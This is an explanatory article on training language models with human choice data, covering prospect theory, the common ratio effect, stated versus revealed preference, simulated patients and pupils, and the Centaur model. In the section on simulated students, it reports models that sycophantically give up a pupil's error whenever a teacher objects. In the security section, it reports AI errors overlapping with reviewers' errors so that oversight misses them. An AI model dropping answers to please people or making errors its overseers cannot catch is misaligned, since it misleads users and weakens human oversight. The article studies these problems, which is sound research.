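# Human choice data as a training target for language models

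## What choice data is and how it differs from the usual training signal

Human choice data are records of what people picked from a defined set of options, such as which of two gambles to take, how to split a sum of money, or which patient to treat next. Psychologists and economists have gathered such records for decades to study how people decide. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn mostly from ordinary text and then from judgements about which of two answers is better. Some researchers propose also training or testing these models on human choices. They disagree about what a model should learn from those choices, because people often choose in ways that break rules they say they want to follow.

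### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers begin with pretraining. They run large collections of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the word that comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as in an exam paper.

Post-training is the later work that makes the model usable. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, distinguish several kinds, including instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reasoning training, which aims at correct answers with the steps written out. The usual recipe relies mainly on two kinds of human input, demonstrations and preference labels. For a demonstration, a person writes a good answer to a request, and training makes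 that answer more probable. For a preference label, the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater marks the better one. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, a second model that tends to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by those scores, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Either way, the signal consists of what Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) call "explicitly declared human preferences" in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*.

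### Choosing for oneself and rating an answer

A choice record looks different from the usual training signal. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing. A typical family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. The money was imaginary, but participants were told to decide as if it were real. Eighty per cent took the sure 3,000 and 20% took the gamble. The same people also chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 35% chose the gamble for 3,000 and 65% chose the one for 4,000.

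Suppose one of these people later works as a rater, comparing two answers to a user who asked an assistant which option to take in the first problem. One answer recommends the sure 3,000. The other calculates that the gamble pays 3,200 on average and recommends that. The rater could reasonably mark the second answer as better, since its arithmetic is right and it gives a reason, and still take the sure money when the choice is their own. The rating would then favor the gamble and the choice would favor the sure 3,000, without the rater having been careless or dishonest.

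A
 person making a choice picks the outcome itself, whereas a rater judges a piece of text, often under written guidelines, and does not live with the outcome. A choice record also shows exactly what the person gave up. A preference label shows only that the rater preferred one text to another, for reasons that may mix accuracy, tone and length.

### Why the common pattern is a problem for expected utility

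The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In the first problem, the gamble is worth 0.80 × 4,000 = 3,200, against 3,000 for the sure option. In the second, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.20 × 4,000 = 800, and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.25 × 3,000 = 750. Someone who cared only about expected value would choose the chance of 4,000 both times.

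Few people think that this is the only sensible way to choose. A second 3,000 may matter less to a family than the first, and expected utility theory allows for that. It replaces each amount of money with a utility, a number for how much that amount is worth to the person, and then takes the average. A cautious person may take the sure 3,000 and the 25% chance of 3,000. A bolder one may go for the 4,000 in both problems. The combination that the theory rules out is the sure 3,000 in the first problem with the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the two choices imply:

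$$u(3000) > 0.80\,u(4000)$$

$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000), \text{ and so } 0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000)$$

No utility function satisfies both lines, whatever the person's attitude to risk. The second problem is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, which is why economists call the pattern the common ratio effect. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the general form, in which a person chooses between a middle prize for certain and a higher prize with probability *p*, and then between the same two prizes with both probabilities multiplied by *r*. In this example, *p* is 0.80 and *r* is 0.25.

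The published shares imply only that between 45% and 65% of people made the combination of choices that the theory forbids, since 80% took the sure option in one problem and 65% took the long shot in the other. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that over half of their respondents violated the theory, counting violations in either direction. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) notes that the raw data no longer exist, so the exact count cannot be recovered.

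Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of such choices, changes two parts of the calculation. First, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Second, people multiply these values by decision weights instead of the stated probabilities. A certain outcome has a weight of 1, but a high probability such as 80% has a weight below 0.80.

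An example with made-up numbers illustrates how this produces the pattern. Suppose 4,000 has a value of 1 and 3,000 a value of 0.78, and probabilities of 80%, 25% and 20% carry weights of 0.60, 0.29 and 0.26. The sure 3,000 then has a value of 0.78, higher than the 0.60 for an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second problem, the 20% chance of 4,000 has a value of 0.26 and the 25% chance of 3,000 about 0.23, so the order reverses. Prospect theory is descriptive, meaning that it describes how people do choose. Economists have long used expected utility as a normative theory, an account of how people ought to choose. Kahneman and Tversky did not offer prospect theory as a normative replacement, and said that the departures from expected utility it describes lead to consequences no one should accept, such as choosing an option that is worse in every respect.

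### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a survey answer or a rating. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. Ellis and Huang illustrate the weakness of stated preferences with a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Past bookings might have shown the agent that this traveller pays to avoid long waits.

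Choices are less precise than words can in principle be, because a handful of choices is compatible with many different preferences. Someone might take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. If they maximise expected utility, the choice shows only that 3,000 is worth more than four fifths of what 4,000 is worth to them. Under prospect theory, they may value the two amounts almost in proportion to their size and take the 3,000 because they give extra weight to certainty. They may also have chosen by mistake. The record is the same in all three cases, so inferring what someone wants from a choice requires a theory of how people choose.

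### One pair of problems, four training labels

To train a model on these two problems, a developer has to choose the right output from at least four candidates.

| Target | 3,000 for sure, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people choosing each option | 80% and 20% | 35% and 65% |
| Majority choice | 3,000 for sure | 20% chance of 4,000 |
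| Higher expected value | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
| What a person endorses after seeing the inconsistency | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |

In the second problem, most people choose the option that the arithmetic favors, so a developer could not use such problems to find out whether a model had learned to copy people or to calculate. The first problem can distinguish the two because most people choose against the arithmetic.

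Recording the share of answers that went to each option preserves disagreement. The choices13k dataset, for example, gives these shares for about 13,000 gambling problems. Shares do not show which individuals were consistent from one problem to the next. For that, a developer needs records of individual participants, such as the session transcripts in Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues assembled.

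Majority labels discard the size of the majority, so a 65–35 split and a 99–1 split become the same label. A narrow majority may also reverse in a new sample. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) put Kahneman and Tversky's problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The contrast between two of the problems held up, but answers to the second split 51 to 49, so a majority label for it would be close to a coin toss.

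The label based on expected value requires no human data. It also counts ordinary caution as an error, but expected utility theory does not. A person who takes 3,000 for sure when that is a month's income is being consistent, as long as they are equally cautious in the second problem.

The fourth target is the most attractive in principle and the hardest to obtain. Nobody can now ask the 95 respondents what they would have said if they had seen their two answers side by side. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to correct such inconsistencies once they noticed them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this in a laboratory with 110 participants, mostly students. They first asked participants whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule was the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome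 should not change which of the two is better. The common ratio pattern violates this axiom. Most participants (83%) wanted the rule, but many then violated it when choosing between lotteries. The experimenters showed them each conflict and let them revise whatever they liked.

In 34% of the 96 conflicts over independence, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. In 16% they gave up the rule, and in 47% they left the contradiction unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts, since participants left more of them late in the session than early on, though in the main experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Still, for nearly half of the conflicts, the procedure yields no settled answer for a developer to train on. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design and tested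 four other rules. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional.

A person who wants to be consistent in the common ratio pair can switch either to the gamble in the first problem or to the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second. Both changes satisfy the axiom, so the developer has to ask the person which one they prefer.

### Noise, and how to score a prediction

People faced with the same problem twice do not always give the same answer. The softmax choice rule is a common way to represent this. If options A and B have values *U* to the chooser, the probability of picking A is

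$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\beta U_A}}{e^{\beta U_A}+e^{\beta U_B}}$$

where β, which is zero or more, sets how sharply choice responds to value. Take expected values in thousands for the first problem, 3.2 for the gamble and 3.0 for the sure option. With β at 0 the chooser picks at random. With β at 1 the gamble gets 55% of choices, and with β at 10 it gets 88%. Reward models for standard preference tuning commonly rest on the same formula, with the scores of two answers in place of the values of two gambles.

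A noisy expected-value rule predicts that at least 50% will choose the gamble, whatever the value of β, so it cannot explain why only 20% did. Adding noise to expected utility instead can fit the first problem, but not both problems at once. To get 80% for the sure option, β times the gap in utility has to be about 1.39. In the second problem every probability is a quarter as large, so that product shrinks to about 0.35, and the rule predicts that 59% will choose the 25% chance of 3,000, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found 35%.

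Noise makes individual records harder to interpret, though. If everyone followed this noisy rule and the two choices were independent, about 33% of people would show the forbidden combination and only 12% its mirror image. Blavatskyy and colleagues explain that scaled-down gambles differ little in expected utility, so random errors are more likely when people choose between them. Some of the people whom a dataset marks as inconsistent may therefore have consistent preferences but make random errors when choosing.

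Researchers often score a model's predictions of such choices by negative log-likelihood, which for a single choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person took. A model that puts 80% on the sure 3,000 scores 0.22 when somebody takes it and 1.61 when somebody takes the gamble. Its average over Kahneman and Tversky's respondents is 0.50. A model that puts 99% on the sure option averages 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 50%, even though its best guess is right four times out of five. Predicting the true share gives the lowest possible average, so anyone who trains or tests on this score has in effect chosen the first row of the table. Pretraining lowers the same quantity, but for the next word of a text instead of a person's choice.

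Binz and colleagues use this score to measure what they call behavioural alignment, the similarity between a model's behaviour and people's. They distinguish it from alignment in the safety researchers' sense, which is whether a model complies with human preferences and values. A model can have either kind of alignment without the other. One that takes the gamble in one run out of five matches the respondents very well, but a customer who has handed it their savings presumably does not want it to gamble that often just because a fifth of strangers would. An assistant that always does what its user wants may predict poorly what people in general do.

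### Why researchers use small, artificial problems

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with few options, known payoffs or limits, and recorded human choices to compare with. These constraints let researchers work out what each theory implies. Kahneman and Tversky observed that in ordinary life, nobody can measure probabilities and utilities well enough to do more than a crude test. Experimenters can also attach real money to choices. Ellis and Huang drew one decision at random for each participant and played out the chosen lottery for money, which gave people a reason to treat every problem as the one that might be paid.

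The drawback is that results depend on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 143 versions of the common ratio experiment from 39 articles. They found the usual effect in 59.4%, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had written that experiments with both real and hypothetical payoffs confirmed the main findings behind their theory. The size of the payoff also seems to matter, because in the larger collection the effect became more frequent as imaginary sums grew and less frequent as real sums grew. Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions used large imaginary sums and simply stated odds, both of which favour the effect. The 80% and 65% are therefore better read as results of that design than as general constants of human choice.

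Single gambles also leave out repetition. An investor or an insurer makes similar bets many times, so good and bad luck partly cancel. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies with 2,391 participants, in which common ratio effects shrank but did not vanish when people would play a gamble many times. Outside the laboratory, people also have to find the options, guess the odds, and consider how their decision affects others, none of which is part of choosing between two lotteries on a page.

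Wording alone can change which option people choose. Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 people a two-stage version of the second problem. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. If it continued, people got the option they had chosen in advance, either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall odds are the same as those of the 25% and 20% gambles, but 78% chose the 3,000, compared with 35% in the plain version. A dataset that stored only prizes and final probabilities would have one entry for both versions, and the label on that entry would depend on which version the experimenter used.

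## The view that models should learn to choose as people do, errors included

The simplest way to use choice data is to train a model to match the share of people who chose each option. A model trained this way on Kahneman and Tversky's two problems would split its answers much as their respondents did. It would violate expected utility theory about as often as people do, which supporters of this approach would count as success.

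Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, called for AI systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate" human cognitive biases, which they define as systematic deviations from rationality. They picked 20 of the roughly 200 biases in the literature and suggested how AI might use them. For example, people tend to prefer things as they are, so they may trust a system more if it recommends small changes. Opponents call the general aim empirical alignment, which *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) describes as making AI systems act in line with observed human behaviour.

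Supporters of this view give four main reasons, which concern different kinds of model. A predictor estimates how likely a person is to choose each option. A simulator draws choices from those probabilities to imitate the person. An assistant advises a user or acts for them. Predictors and simulators should obviously reflect human errors, but it is much less clear that assistants should make them.

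### Standing in for patients, pupils and citizens

Trainee therapists practise on simulated patients, and developers test tutoring software on simulated pupils. Planners could test a new road layout on simulated drivers. A simulated pupil who never makes mistakes gives the software nothing to correct, and simulated drivers who all find the fastest route are little use to a planner, because real drivers don't all do so.

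The easiest way to get such stand-ins for people is to ask an ordinary chat model to choose as a person would. This reproduces average behaviour fairly well. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) reports that models choosing routes under uncertainty show biases that prospect theory predicts, without anyone fitting the theory's parameters to individual travellers. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT agents matched average human behaviour on well-known biases such as the preference for the status quo, but struggled to match particular individuals. When prompted to be biased, the agents exaggerated the biases.

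*The Average Patient* (2026) measured how much variety is lost when language models simulate psychiatric patients. Seventeen models filled in psychiatric questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, which asks how often someone has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Each model was given a one-line description of a patient with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression, and the researchers compared its answers with those of real people who had the same total score. Simulated patients with the same total usually had much the same symptoms, though real people with equal scores may have quite different ones. Across the questionnaires, models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than people. On the PHQ-9 and a similar questionnaire for anxiety, at least 99% of high-scoring simulated patients reported every symptom, excluding the PHQ-9's item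 on self-harm, compared with 47% to 62% of real people with the same scores. The study also cites earlier work in which models standing in for survey respondents varied less than the public does.

Even people faking an injury came closer than the models did to answering "not at all" as often as injured people. In one of the datasets, researchers had told 39 uninjured students to feign an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. No model playing an injured student had a ratio above 0.37.

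Variation was lost partly because the models were given too little information. A label with four possible severities carries at most two bits, so simulated patients can differ only by that much plus the randomness in each answer, and the models answered with very little randomness. When the researchers gave a model a real person's symptom profile to put into words, the simulated interviews regained half to two thirds of the variation.

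Someone who reads one transcript at a time may never notice the problem. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) asked people to distinguish virtual patients' answers from real patients' answers, and participants did worse than chance on the virtual patients' answers.

Simulated pupils give up their mistakes too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a pupil's wrong answer to a maths problem and told them to respond to a teacher as that pupil would. The teacher addressed the misconception behind the answer, or addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the simulated pupil then switched to the correct answer, the researchers' score is

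$$\text{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac{1}{2}(F_M+F_G)$$

A pupil with a real misconception should switch mainly in the first case, and so score well above zero. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time in the three cases, for a score of 0.10. Several models scored close to zero, apparently because they solved the problem afresh as soon as anyone objected. Further training raised the score by as much as 0.56. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, so the gain shows that a model can learn to hold on to a mistake, but does not yet show that it does so as children do.

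*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that when tutors are tested on simulated students, unfaithful simulations can solve too many problems and make weak tutoring look successful. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) want designers to specify what a simulated learner knows, what errors it makes and how teaching changes both. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a more direct method, which trains each simulator on a real learner's records and scores it on that learner's held-out records.

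Of the four reasons, this one best supports including errors. The failures concern the spread of answers and the persistence of mistakes, both of which appear in records of real people and which a one-line prompt lacks. But most of this evidence shows that prompting falls short, not that training on choice data would fix the problem. It is also a reason to build simulators, and doesn't bear on how an assistant should choose.

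### Predicting what a user will do

An assistant that assumes its user always takes the best option will plan badly for a user who doesn't. If someone never opens a tax form until the last weekend before the deadline, a reminder two months earlier probably won't help.

Researchers have studied models that learn to choose as people do mostly in games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) used recordings of pairs of people playing together for behaviour cloning, which trains a model to repeat the move a person made in the same situation. One clone served as the model of a human partner that a developer would have, and another stood in for the real human at test time. The clones were crude, and some kept walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*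 (2024), clones predicted people's moves with 75% to 79% accuracy and fitted those moves significantly better than a model that assumed optimal play.

This seems to help the human partner only in some situations. In one layout of that game, 10 of 12 people went for the same goal as an AI that took account of how they would read its moves, compared with 5 of 13 people playing with an AI trained by playing against itself. In another layout, the two AIs performed almost identically. Each group had only about a dozen players, so even the first difference is weak evidence.

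Chess illustrates the difference between predicting and acting. The Maia engines in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) learned from human games, with a separate engine for each skill level. They predicted between 46% and 52% of human moves, and their worst result equalled the best that the strong engines Stockfish and Leela achieved at any level. Searching ahead through possible continuations contributes much of an engine's strength, but adding it made Maia's predictions worse. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which used Maia in place of the human in a human–machine team, found that Maia favoured captures and checks more than Leela did, as people reportedly do, but did not show their supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards.

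A chess coach could use a strong engine to find a good move and Maia, which predicts human moves, to judge whether a pupil is likely to miss it. An assistant that missed the move too would not help the coach find it. The argument from prediction therefore supports reproducing human errors in the part of a system that predicts what the user will do, but it does not settle how the part that gives advice should work.

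### Mistakes that people can anticipate

The argument for giving assistants themselves human-like mistakes comes from security. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that societies have long experience of how people go wrong. Casinos rotate their dealers because people slip when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments. These safeguards work because human errors follow patterns. People make more errors at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they often admit when they are out of their depth. Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that language models made errors at seemingly random times and with full confidence. They proposed either developing new safeguards for such errors or training models to make more human-like ones, possibly by penalising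 unintelligible mistakes more heavily.

This proposal is more about the form of mistakes than their content. A model could make most of its errors on hard questions and say when it is unsure without ever showing the common ratio effect. Training on people's choices between gambles would teach it particular human errors, but there is no obvious reason this would make its other errors less strange.

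Training a model to make the same errors as people also makes those errors harder to correct, because reviewers can correct a mistake only if they don't share it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions like those that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%.

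People were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. They would have been right on 62.5% if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, so the two sets of errors already overlap considerably. If a model made exactly the same errors as its reviewers, they would be right on none of the questions it got wrong. The overlap was larger among people who saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers before deciding. They were right on 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, although the study was not designed to prove that seeing the answers caused the drop.

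Knowing that a system errs may not stop people from following its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated a bad assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if AI research agents learn from systematically flawed human judgements, they will make errors that human review is unlikely to catch.

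Schneier and Sanders could reply that many safeguards don't depend on the reviewer's own judgement. A nurse who counts the instruments finds the missing clamp whether or not she would have left it behind herself. That is fair, but the count would also catch a clamp left behind by a robot. It requires a known type of error, which need not be a human one. The security argument therefore supports making an assistant's errors predictable more strongly than it supports making them match ours.

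### Shortcuts that are sensible under limits

Some choices that look like errors may be sensible. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue that people rely on rules of thumb because they have little time, little data and limited computing power, and that these rules can beat more elaborate methods when the future differs from the past. They propose deliberately building such biases into learning algorithms.

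Their main technical argument rests on a standard result in statistics. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, variance is how much they would change if the method had learned from a different sample, and noise is what no method can predict. Suppose a rule of thumb has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, and an elaborate method has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, the rule of thumb has the smaller error, 5 against 9. With nine times as much data, both variances might fall to a ninth, and the elaborate method would then have the smaller error, 1 against about 1.4.

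Fabi and Hagendorff accept that human biases probably don't help a system that has almost unlimited computing power and works on a fixed type of problem. They call their proposals tentative and do not offer a working system. Gulati and colleagues point to one small success, a spam filter that used two human reasoning biases and outperformed other methods when training data were scarce and skewed.

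This argument supports giving an assistant useful shortcuts, but not human ones in particular, because a developer can test whether a shortcut improves accuracy without asking whether people use it. The argument doesn't apply very well to the choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, where all the odds are given and the arithmetic takes one line.

Two training methods put human biases in the formula that values a model's answers, but neither sets out to make the model itself avoid losses or misjudge odds when it chooses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its training objective on prospect theory's account of how people value gains and losses. It needs only a mark of good or bad for each answer instead of a comparison between two, and it matched or beat methods that use preference labels on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff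 and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the human distortion of probabilities to several training objectives. The modified objectives could match the results of training on a model's freshly generated answers while using older data, and training ran up to six times faster.

### How Centaur learns from recorded choices

Centaur is the leading attempt to train a language model on human choices at scale. It grew out of a smaller project, *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models* (Binz and Schulz, 2024; first released in 2023). Binz and Schulz left Meta's LLaMA model unchanged and fitted a simple statistical model that predicts people's choices from LLaMA's internal activations. On choices13k, this model had a total negative log-likelihood of 48,002 (lower is better), against 49,448 for BEAST, a specialised model of choice between gambles, and 96,249 for LLaMA alone. When fitted to two tasks,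 it also predicted choices in a third task better than chance.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, began by converting 160 experiments into text. They chose experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be put into words without losing much information. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, every choice and any feedback. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes sample transcripts. In one, a participant chooses repeatedly among four options labelled L, G, O and U, gets 84 points for L, 90 for G, 53 for O and 24 for U, and then goes back to G. Double angle brackets mark each choice.

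The researchers then adapted Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They did not change those parameters, and trained small additions called low-rank adapters instead. A layer of the model multiplies its input $X$ by a large grid of numbers $W$. An adapter adds a second route from input to output:

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Here $L_1$ reduces the input to eight numbers, $L_2$ expands those eight to the size of the output, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the second route. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million numbers in $W$, while its adapter has about 131,000. In the whole model, the adapters had 0.15% as many parameters as the original. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. It went through the data only once because further passes led the model to overfit.

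During training, the model read each transcript and assigned probabilities to what came next, as in pretraining. The difference lies in which words counted. The researchers computed the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only on the words that recorded a participant's choice:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in H}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

$H$ is the set of positions that hold human responses, and $N$ is the number of these positions. The model used instructions, earlier choices and feedback as context, but it was not trained to predict them.

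This is the average negative log-likelihood again, so it is lowest when the model predicts the true share of choices. To see why, suppose a share $q$ of people in some situation choose option A, and the model gives A a probability $p$. Its average loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p=q$, so learning which option is most common is not enough.

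Centaur is trained to match the share of people with the same transcript so far who make each choice. Someone who has taken the safe option ten times in a row is more likely than average to take it again, and Centaur can learn that. The loss doesn't depend on whether a choice was wise, so a common mistake raises the predicted probability just as a common good choice does. To reproduce the spread of human choices, a user has to draw answers at random from the predicted probabilities, because always taking the most probable answer would reproduce only the majority's choice.

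### How well Centaur predicts people

For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. They compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics. For choices between gambles, for example, the specialised model was a version of prospect theory with eight adjustable parameters. Other tests changed the experiment. One replaced a story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task that had two in training. Another used logic questions in the style of a law school admission test, a type of problem the researchers had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better.

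| Test | Responses | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, an average of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person went on to make, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The extra training improved predictions in every experiment, and Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one. On the logic questions, the typical figure was only 19%, so the predictions remained poor despite the improvement. Centaur also did better than Llama on six further kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although one of these differences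 could have been due to chance.

The comparison put the specialised models at some disadvantage. In the main test, each had a single set of parameters for all participants, so a prospect theory model would make the same prediction for a bold person as for a timid one. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust its predictions. The researchers checked how much this mattered in choices13k and in an experiment on choosing between sooner and later rewards. When they showed Centaur each problem on its own, it only matched the specialised models, so at least in those two experiments, its lead came from using the participant's earlier choices. In the test with a third option, the specialised model had to use parameters fitted to the two-option task, which probably explains much of its poor score.

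Predicting the next choice is easier than playing a whole session, because errors can build up when a model continues from its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on whole sessions. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. In a task that distinguishes people who repeat rewarded choices from people who plan ahead, Centaur's simulated participants, like the human ones, included both kinds and mixtures of the two. The patients simulated by prompting lacked this variety, although nobody has shown that Centaur would produce it in a psychiatric interview.

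Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and followed the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule. In the cases where the rule failed and Centaur succeeded, the researchers found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations predicted as well as Centaur and, unlike Centaur, was easy to understand.

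The training did not make Llama worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But most of the participants came from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and the transcripts rarely include a participant's age or background. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging a model like this requires examining its training data carefully.

### From a prediction to an action

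Centaur is a predictor, and it becomes a simulator when someone draws choices from its probabilities. An assistant could use it without copying the people it describes. It would consider each thing it might do, $a$, predict how the user would respond, and pick the action with the best expected result:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_c P(c\mid a)\,V(c)$$

$P(c\mid a)$ is the probability that the user makes choice $c$ after the assistant does $a$, and $V(c)$ is how good that choice is for the user. Suppose a user wants to save more but ignores most reminders. If a predictor gives a 20% chance that the user will act on a reminder sent today and a 60% chance for one sent on payday, the assistant should wait until payday. The user's habit of ignoring reminders affects $P$, but the assistant does not need to share that habit.

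Researchers can estimate $P$ directly from records of choices, but to estimate $V$ they also need some way of telling which choices the user would regret. The formula works just as well if $V$ is a seller's profit, and Gulati and colleagues note that casinos and makers of addictive apps have long made money from predictable human biases.

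## The views that human errors should be kept out

A reminder to save helps only a user who wants to save more, and the user's past choices may suggest the opposite. Researchers who would keep human errors out of a model's goals deal with this in two ways. Some treat choices as evidence and try to infer what people wanted. Others would start from explicit principles instead of observed behaviour. Both groups would object to a model that takes the sure 3,000 just because 80% of people did. The first would ask why people took it, and the second which rule an adviser should follow.

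### Habits and impulses in the data

Much of the evidence for inferring what people want comes from recommender systems, the programs that select what a person sees next on a shopping site or social network. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that these systems often serve users badly because designers assume that behaviour shows what people rationally want and what is good for them.

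Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. Most smokers want to quit, so a system trained on their habits would learn a preference that many of them reject. Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its past decisions, and the results revealed a gender bias that had gone unnoticed in the individual decisions. Choice data can also mislead when people make no obvious mistake. If people save more from future raises than from present pay, an algorithm trained only on data from the first scheme would infer that people like to save, and one trained only on data from the second would infer that they don't.

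In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has settled on keeping a few small bags in the house. Because these run out quickly, the pantry orders bigger bags, and then more of them. It has learned what the owner will eat, but its makers promised it would learn the owner's preferences, by which Kleinberg and colleagues mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously.

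Their best real-world case is an audit of Facebook. The Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. It ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the auditors adjusted for the user's interest in the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same bias, and people seem to choose friends more slowly than they scroll. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, but time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task, so quick, automatic clicking is a plausible cause.

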